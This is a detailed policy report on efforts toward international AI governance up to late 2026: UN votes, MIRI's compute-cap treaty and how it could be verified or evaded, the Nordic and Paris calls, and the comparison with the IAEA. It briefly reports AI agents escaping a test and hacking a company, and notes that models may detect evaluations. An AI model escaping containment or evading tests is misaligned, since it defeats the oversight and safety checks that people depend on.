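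The UN's Panel is not allowed to make recommendations and its Dialogue is not set up to make decisions, so a country can take part every year without changing anything. The arrangement is still useful, because most governments cannot assess a frontier model themselves. The Panel also notes that, by UNCTAD's count, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Dialogue's two-day meeting in Geneva at least lets their officials question the scientists and hear what other governments plan to do.

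The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could go a little further. Under the resolution, its co-chairs are to hold consultations between governments to find some common ground on priorities, and states might have to agree on wording for the first time in the process.

### Three decisions about three different questions

States were answering a different question in each of the Assembly's decisions on the Panel and the Dialogue, so the shift from consensus to votes of 117 to 2 and then 79 to 57 does not necessarily show a collapse in support.

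| Date | What states decided | Result | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Whether to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms | Consensus | No state asked for a vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Whether to appoint the 40 proposed members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | UN overreach (United States); one member's ties to the Russian state (Ukraine) |
| 24 November 2026 | Whether to approve a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, in committee | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | The procedure and the draft's content |

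The General Assembly voted in February because the United States asked it to. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies on which economic competition will depend. She did not criticise any of the 40 experts. Neither institution can regulate anything, so she was objecting to what they might lead to. Her objection also applied to a decision the Assembly had taken six months earlier without a vote.

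Paraguay was the only state to join the United States in voting against the list of experts. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine's delegate said he supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the Russian expert, who he said held a management post at a state-owned bank. Because states voted on a single list, Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing everyone. Mexico regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the whole list. The United States clearly lost, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so the result doesn't show that nearly every state wanted the Panel.

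The November vote was on a new text, which Russia had drafted and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua had co-sponsored. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives its title as a resolution in support of the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. The thirteen-paragraph text affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for respect for human rights in its use. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, asks for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses.

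Brazil, China and India voted for it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said its supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by a handful of states and corporations. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) sets out the opponents' more specific reasons. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance there. That process was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and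 approaches.

Most of these governments had supported the Panel. The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had welcomed its members in February, but in November they voted against a resolution with support for the Panel in its title. They seem to have feared that Russia would use a harmless-looking text to shape the next round of negotiations. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. The suspicion was understandable because the cybercrime convention also began with a Russian draft that won 79 votes, though the new draft does not open treaty talks.

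Some states in the middle cared more about practical matters. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. The lack of funding is easier to fix than the quarrel between Russia and the West, and fixing it would probably help those countries more than the resolution would.

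The draft passed, but the number of abstentions is uncertain. Russian media give 42, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure is slightly more plausible because it would mean 183 states took part, about as many as in two other votes the committee took at the time. But EconoTimes also gives 47 for one of those votes, on trade, and may have copied the number by mistake.

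In early December 2026 the text still needed the full Assembly's approval, and the Assembly was due to consider it that month. Every member state also sits on the committee, so the Assembly will probably adopt the text too, although it would fail if eleven of the states that voted for it voted against it instead. If the Assembly adopts it, the Panel and the Dialogue will continue much as before, and many of their supporters will have voted against the resolution backing them.

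## Proposals for a treaty on AGI and superintelligence

The UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to advise states to negotiate a treaty, but a smaller panel with a looser mandate had already done so in its May 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. Groups outside the UN have also written proposals. The most detailed one would ban training any AI model above a fixed size, and it depends on inspectors being able to find computer chips.

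### The 2025 report on AGI

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) requested the report. Neither the Assembly nor any government commissioned it. The council is a group of former Assembly presidents that dates from 1992 and has no powers under the UN Charter. The blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords.

The former presidents asked Jerome Glenn, who heads a think tank called the Millennium Project, to form and chair a panel. Its nine members included Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. They served in their personal capacities, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The report's Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la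 Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), records that all nine thought AGI was possible within the decade.

The report was advice from nine experts to a group of retired diplomats and politicians, who passed it on to the president of the General Assembly. Some press coverage overstated its authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, for example, attributed its warning to the United Nations itself.

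The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and discuss four proposals there:

- **An observatory** would follow research that could lead to AGI and warn governments early. The Scientific Panel now does part of this work, but it reviews existing research, and an early warning would often need information from inside a company.
- **A certification system** would check that an AGI system is secure, does not deceive people and stays under control. The panel also wrote that leading developers had no viable way to prevent the worst risks with high confidence. A certificate would therefore vouch for something that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.
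- **A framework convention** would set common goals and leave the details to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. It would define levels of risk, with responses from shared standards and licences up to joint research centres for the most dangerous work. It would also set "tripwires", signs of danger that oblige states to act.
- **A feasibility study** would examine whether the UN should have an agency for AGI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

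The panel did not define the risk levels or the tripwires. Glenn (2026) later gave an example in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents. He attributed to the head of Microsoft's AI division the view that people should shut a system down once it can improve its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. These are sensible concerns, but a system that met all four conditions might be hard to shut down, so a treaty would need to require action at earlier signs.

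### What the Assembly did with it

The Assembly does not appear to have acted on any of the proposals. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, a majority of UN members (at least 97 states) can require a special session. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes an open letter of September 2024, before the panel existed, in which campaigners asked for one. In March 2026, Fucsko (2026) was still arguing for one in *A Necessary Precaution*, in support of another letter, issued through the Club of Rome, a think tank.

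In September 2025 the former presidents discussed AGI over dinner with Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly. Glenn (2025), in *Mini Trip Report*, wrote that they also discussed a working group on AGI within the new Scientific Panel. He added that he was arranging briefings for UN members. Eight months later his slides still listed the special session under "for discussion". They also included a quotation from Bengio, who regretted that the Scientific Panel had no such group. He explained that the Panel's members worried more about present harms and inequality, and that both academics and people with ties to industry resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the Panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

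He was too pessimistic about that, since the Panel covered loss of control in both its July report and its September brief. The AGI report may have helped keep the issue under discussion.

### Draft agreements from outside the UN

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop general AI from becoming more capable until scientists know how to control it. They think this could take decades.

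The proposed limits are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and have to accept monitoring. The ban would start at 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low by 2025 standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum for a new model.

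Because better methods can replace computing power, the MIRI draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. The United States and China would form an executive council that makes new decisions by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body below it. Other countries could join the agreement and eventually the council. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a state broke the ban, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

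*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A company could develop a model above a compute threshold only under outside supervision. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. MIRI's proposal would stop large training runs even if no one had found a problem, while this treaty would let a company continue until auditors found one. That makes the treaty easier for companies to accept, but it relies on tests that a model may detect.

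The review also found that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds than national laws do. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a moratorium two years before MIRI did, with a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

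The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an appeal to governments and has no treaty text. Its organisers launched it on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses that should never be allowed. The encyclopaedia article *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the appeal gives examples, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission and the use of AI in nuclear warfare and mass surveillance, but does not fix any particular lines.

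| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Parties needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCPGA's framework convention | Risk levels and tripwires, not yet defined | Standards, licences or joint research, depending on the risk | As many UN members as possible | None specified |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations; approval from 10²² | Ban such training and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then everyone else | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
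| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Accept audits and pause if the risk is unacceptable | At least the countries with leading developers | A halt to the model's development |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Crossing a line that governments would choose | Prevent that behaviour or use | Governments in general | "Robust" enforcement, without details |

The table makes the support look broader than it is, because the same people turn up repeatedly. Russell sat on the AGI panel and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, one of the appeal's three coordinators according to iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*. Another panel member, José Jaime Villalobos, leads work on a further draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, according to Glenn. This is normal for a small field, but a diplomat should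 not count each document as a separate expert opinion.

### The red lines deadline

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any enforceable red lines, and the appeal's deadline is less than a month away. The closest they have come is the Paris Call for AI Safety, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory will list the non-sensitive results.

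These promises deal with some of the same dangers as the red lines appeal, but the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. A company can build an off switch without promising to use it in particular circumstances, which a red line would have to name. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the red lines appeal, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth.

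In September, 22 political leaders signed a statement in favour of common standards and a possible new UN institution. It set no thresholds either, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General asked governments to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). This in effect sets a new deadline almost a year after the old one.

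The appeal's vagueness probably helped it gather signatures, since people who worry about self-replicating AI could sign alongside people who worry about surveillance. That vagueness would help much less in a negotiation. Testers can try to determine in a laboratory whether a model copies itself to another computer, but whether a government's cameras amount to mass surveillance is a political question that many governments would rather not let other countries decide.

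### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose a company in a country that has joined MIRI's agreement owns 2,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. It has told its government that it uses them only to answer customers' questions. A foreign government suspects that the company is secretly training a new model.

**Counting the chips.** Inspectors first need to know that the chips exist. New ones are relatively easy to track because only a few companies can make them and each sale can go into a register. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them using compulsory reports, sales records, intelligence and data on electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 of them use 1.4 megawatts before cooling. That would hardly stand out in an industrial area, so sales records would probably be more useful than satellites.

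The drafters reject a purely voluntary chip register because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also reject the argument that old chips will soon stop mattering as new ones outnumber them, because a secret project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

**Registering the data centre.** Under the draft treaty, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. The company with 2,000 chips would have to register.

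**Estimating the training compute.** Inspectors can then work out how much training the site could do:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that the draft uses. Chips rarely reach their maximum in practice, because they spend time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of it. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds. The result is:

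2,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁴

In a month, the company could therefore train a model with twice the permitted compute, passing the limit of 10²⁴ after about 15 days. Even if it used the chips at full capacity, it would need almost six days to reach the limit. If inspectors could account for the chips' work more often than that, they would know that no run had started and reached the limit between checks.

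**Inspecting the site.** Inspectors still have to find out how the chips were used, because the calculation shows only what they could have done, and the same hardware can train a model or answer questions. The drafters want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later make many visits unnecessary. For approved runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would also check that the company used only methods on an official list. An unknown method would suggest forbidden research.

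Such access could expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones, as the drafters admit. Another problem is that the executive council must approve, by consensus, any inspection that one government demands of another at short notice. This seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centre. Each would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies to monitor the other, though the draft does protect their work.

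**Listening to whistleblowers.** A chip register can't detect a new algorithm on a researcher's laptop. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview many of them and protect those who report a violation. This could work quite well at a private company whose staff can leave and talk to a foreign journalist, but it would work badly in a secret state laboratory where talking to foreigners is a crime.

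### Small sites and better algorithms

An owner of 16 H100s does not have to register them. At 40% utilisation, the chips would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit for new models, which is why the registration threshold is so low. But they would reach 10²², the threshold for approval, in only 18 days, and 10²³, the limit for further training of an older model, in six months. So the cluster rule helps enforce the ban on large new models far more than it helps enforce the other two limits.

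Our company could also cheat by spreading its 2,000 chips across 125 rented rooms, with 16 in each. This would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have no registered building to visit. Slower connections would make the chips less efficient, but even at 20% utilisation they would reach 10²⁴ in 29 days. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $62 million, which any government and many companies could afford.

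Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model as good as one trained at today's limit would soon need very little hardware:

| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 unregistered H100s |
|---|---|---|
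| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 203 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 68 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 23 days |

States could lower the thresholds every year to keep up, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were, so they want to ban the research as well, even though they call such bans "normally a bad idea". Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

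A training limit also misses improvements that happen after training. Some models give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, and the draft does not cap this use. The drafters believed in 2025 that their limits would be enough if states adopted them at once, but warned that this could change. States would need more invasive controls once a model could do much of the work of AI research, because its owner could then make progress just by running it. Negotiators should probably plan for those controls from the start, given what the Scientific Panel reported in 2026 about AI agents doing research engineering.

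### What states have accepted in a binding text

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the UN and the European Union, has produced the only general treaty on AI so far. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how much governments were willing to sign. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates its adoption to 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature that September, and the first to sign included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

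Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must also offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and keep procedures for assessing and reducing risks. Article 16 requires them to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but each state decides that for itself, so a use may be banned in some states and not others.

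A treaty on AGI would need strong rules in the areas where the convention has weak rules or exemptions. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets a state either apply the same rules or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development before a system's release, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

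A company that trains a very capable model for its own use could fall under the research exemption in the Council of Europe's convention, and a military project would certainly be outside the convention. MIRI's draft treaty covers both cases and would send inspectors to both. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Its parties report to one another on what they have done.

Even this text has been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (encyclopaedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. That ratification counts towards the five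 but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention probably still lacked the necessary ratifications. Canada, Japan, Israel, Iceland and Georgia had signed but not ratified.

The signatures still have some value because they show that governments from several continents accept a general duty to manage the risks of AI. But the terms they accepted let them make most decisions about companies, and all decisions about their armed forces, themselves.

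### Objections and the drafters' replies

Critics of any treaty on AGI can object that the term is unclear. Glenn's 2026 slides divide AGI into early, middle and late stages, and note that some people think the early stage has already arrived. If a treaty used that definition, some governments would consider its duties already in force, while others would wait for more capable systems.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this problem. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say about their intentions. This is a neat legal solution because inspectors can estimate compute, but it moves the disagreement to where the limits should be set. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows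 how much compute is dangerous, that its figures are guesses, and that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers.

Enforcement depends on the two countries that are hardest to punish. Either could block the council's decisions, leaving the other with little beyond the sanctions and threats it already has. The drafters argue that a leader who understood the danger would want to comply, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They do not claim that leaders think this way yet, and propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency between governments.

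In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This does not quite rule out MIRI's council of two, because the council would not be a UN body. But Trump also said that his government would encourage AI and not rein it in, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on large training runs.

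A ban would also reward whoever broke it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They propose including every country and verifying compliance closely. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The nuclear treaty is still useful despite these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

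Because the draft leaves existing chips in use, a government could also break the agreement openly and quickly. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ within a month. The drafters acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would give the rest of the world much more warning, possibly a decade. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using today's AI, and because a stricter treaty would be even harder to win support for.

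Some people worry more about the powers needed to prevent cheating than about cheating itself. Governments would track researchers, suppress some publications and concentrate AI hardware in supervised places, and an authoritarian government could abuse all of these powers. The drafters accept this but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave ten people or fewer in control of it. That argument is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship that might never arise.

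Whether a ban would be worth the benefits it delayed also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The AGI report lists the loss of new medicines and scientific discoveries among the six dangers of doing nothing, and recommends developing AGI under supervision. A ban that lasted decades would postpone many of those benefits, although MIRI's drafters would exempt specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, and let people keep using existing models. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower.

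Developing countries would have a further complaint, which the proposals hardly address. MIRI's draft would offer them supervised access to the technology and would add members to the council only if both the United States and China agreed.

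## The 2026 proposals for an international AI institution and a risk framework

In autumn 2026, political leaders put forward two ideas much milder than a ban on large training runs. Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore a new international institution for frontier AI. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to write a shared framework for managing AI risks. Many of the same people support both ideas, but an institution that checks on companies depends on a treaty, or at least on the cooperation of the countries where those companies work, while a framework can be a document that each country uses as it sees fit.

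### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on one page and has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
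- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of ability at which extra safeguards or consultations begin.

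Only a law can make companies' own testing mandatory. The leaders who signed did not promise to pass one, though many of them head governments that could.

Testing before release may also come too late. The leaders mention AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The harm came from the testing, so a duty to test models before release would have prevented it only if it came with rules on how companies run their tests.

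The wording on the institution is cautious. UN members are only to "explore" it, and "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or just publishing methods for others to use. The leaders also did not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for one earlier that month.

The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By 20 November the number of countries had risen to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reposted UN News article.

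Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the day after the launch that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most companies that build frontier models are based in those six countries. Some of the six may not object to the idea, since leaders often prefer an initiative they can host. France was about to launch its own appeal, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while his country chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

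The signatories have some influence over the absent countries. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which applies to American and Chinese companies that sell there. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But no signatory of the Call has proposed using either source of influence against a company that refuses to have its models tested.

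Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with the leaders' focus in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, arguing that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

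He is right that some of this could start now, and it is awkward that one signatory, the president of the European Commission, runs a body with enforcement powers. But national enforcement does little to help a country when a system developed abroad attacks one of its banks, and criminal penalties usually come after the damage. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate.

### What such an institution would need

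Suppose 40 states set up the institution and agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A company in California then finds in an internal test that its unreleased model can do this.

Somebody has to tell the institution, and whether anyone must do so depends on its mandate. The General Assembly could create the institution by resolution, but it could not require the company or the United States to report anything. A treaty could impose that duty, but only on states that joined. If the United States stayed out, the institution would depend on the company's goodwill, a leak or a request from an American official.

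The institution's testers would then want to confirm the result. Testing the public version of the model would prove little, because companies train their released models to refuse dangerous requests. The testers would need a version without those refusals, the same tools that the company's staff used, and enough computing power to repeat the test many times. The company would worry about theft, and the American government might consider the model a military secret. Testing on the company's premises would reduce the risk of a leak, but the testers would then have to trust that the company had given them the right model.

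Few people can do this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than the UN does. The institution could borrow testers from national bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. That would be quick, but most of the testers would come from a few rich countries, so other members might doubt their findings.

American funding cuts have hit the UN hard, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Contributions from AI companies could fill a gap in the budget but would make the institution dependent on the companies it examines. A compulsory fee for each test would be safer than donations, because a company could not withdraw it after a bad result.

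Finally, the members need rules for calling meetings and making decisions. If they must vote before they can meet, the company's home government and its allies can delay the meeting while the model spreads. It would be better to let the institution's director call a meeting as soon as the testers confirm a result. The rule for making decisions at the meeting is harder to settle. Members are unlikely to accept majority decisions on a model that belongs to one of their own companies, but a consensus rule would let that company's government block any decision.

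A meeting with no power to make decisions could still be useful. The testers could explain which kinds of networks the model can break into, and governments could warn their banks and power companies to repair the weak points before the model's release. Each government could also agree to keep the model off its own market.

The Call settles none of these points, and Hindustan Times notes that governments would have to negotiate the details if they took the idea further. The leaders would have struggled to sign up 22 people from five continents to a more detailed text, but they also have not named a date or place for negotiations.

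### The comparison with the nuclear agency

The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Advocates of an AI agency often make this comparison, which fits the IAEA's history better than its methods.

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The statute directed it to spread peaceful nuclear technology and make sure that its help did not serve military purposes. Joining the agency did not oblige a state to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. A separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency covering all their nuclear material.

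So the agency existed for nearly 13 years before most of its members had to accept full inspections. This supports Støre's approach, because states could found a weak AI institution, let it build expertise and give it stronger powers later, though it is doubtful that they would have 13 years to do this.

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. They mainly look for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. These checks were poor at detecting undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The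 agency responded in 1997 with a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states can choose whether to sign it.

The agency cannot punish a state that cheats. Its board of 35 governments can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, usually by majority vote, and report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. It reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, with China and Russia voting against, and the Council took no action. An AI institution with the same procedure could report an American or Chinese violation to the Council, but either country could veto the Council's response.

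Stolen uranium is also easier to detect than a copied model. If somebody takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a store, the stock no longer matches the inspectors' records, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. A state needs an enrichment plant to turn ordinary uranium into bomb material, but a thief with a copied model needs only enough computers to run it. Chips are more like uranium, so MIRI's draft would have inspectors count them.

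The thresholds also differ, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays the same, while a model's abilities can change after its release. Users can connect it to new tools or train it further, and it may then cross a threshold without its developer noticing.

The biggest difficulty is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The system is therefore strictest with states that have no nuclear weapons. An AI agency designed the same way would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya thoroughly and leave out the countries with most of the frontier models. To be of much use, it would have to start with the powerful states that the nuclear agency mostly leaves alone.

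An AI agency would have an easier task than the IAEA in one respect, because at most a few dozen companies can train a frontier model. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and inspects more than a thousand sites and other locations. In return for inspections, it offers states benefits such as help with cancer treatment and power stations. An AI institution could similarly offer computing power, testing and access to models. The Call touches on this when it asks for expertise and evaluation in all regions. Such an offer may be the best way to win over governments that see AI safety as a concern of rich countries.

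### The Paris Call and access to markets

Unlike the Nordic appeal, President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call of 9 November includes companies among its signatories. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on the first day, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). So did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were missing from this first list.

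Several governments, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, took part in the meeting but were not among these first signatories. The United States sent its treasury secretary. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to disclose known risks, build in ways to interrupt their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All the signatories will improve early warnings of serious incidents and study whether they need a permanent way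 to cooperate. The evaluations should build on an existing network of national AI testing bodies, so they do not have to wait for a new agency.

The promise of access matters most because independent testing is worth little without it. But the French communiqué does not appear to specify which experts count as qualified, or whether they may test a model that the company uses only internally. A company could give a friendly evaluator two days of access before each launch and claim to have kept its promise.

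In a video message to the UN's Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then.

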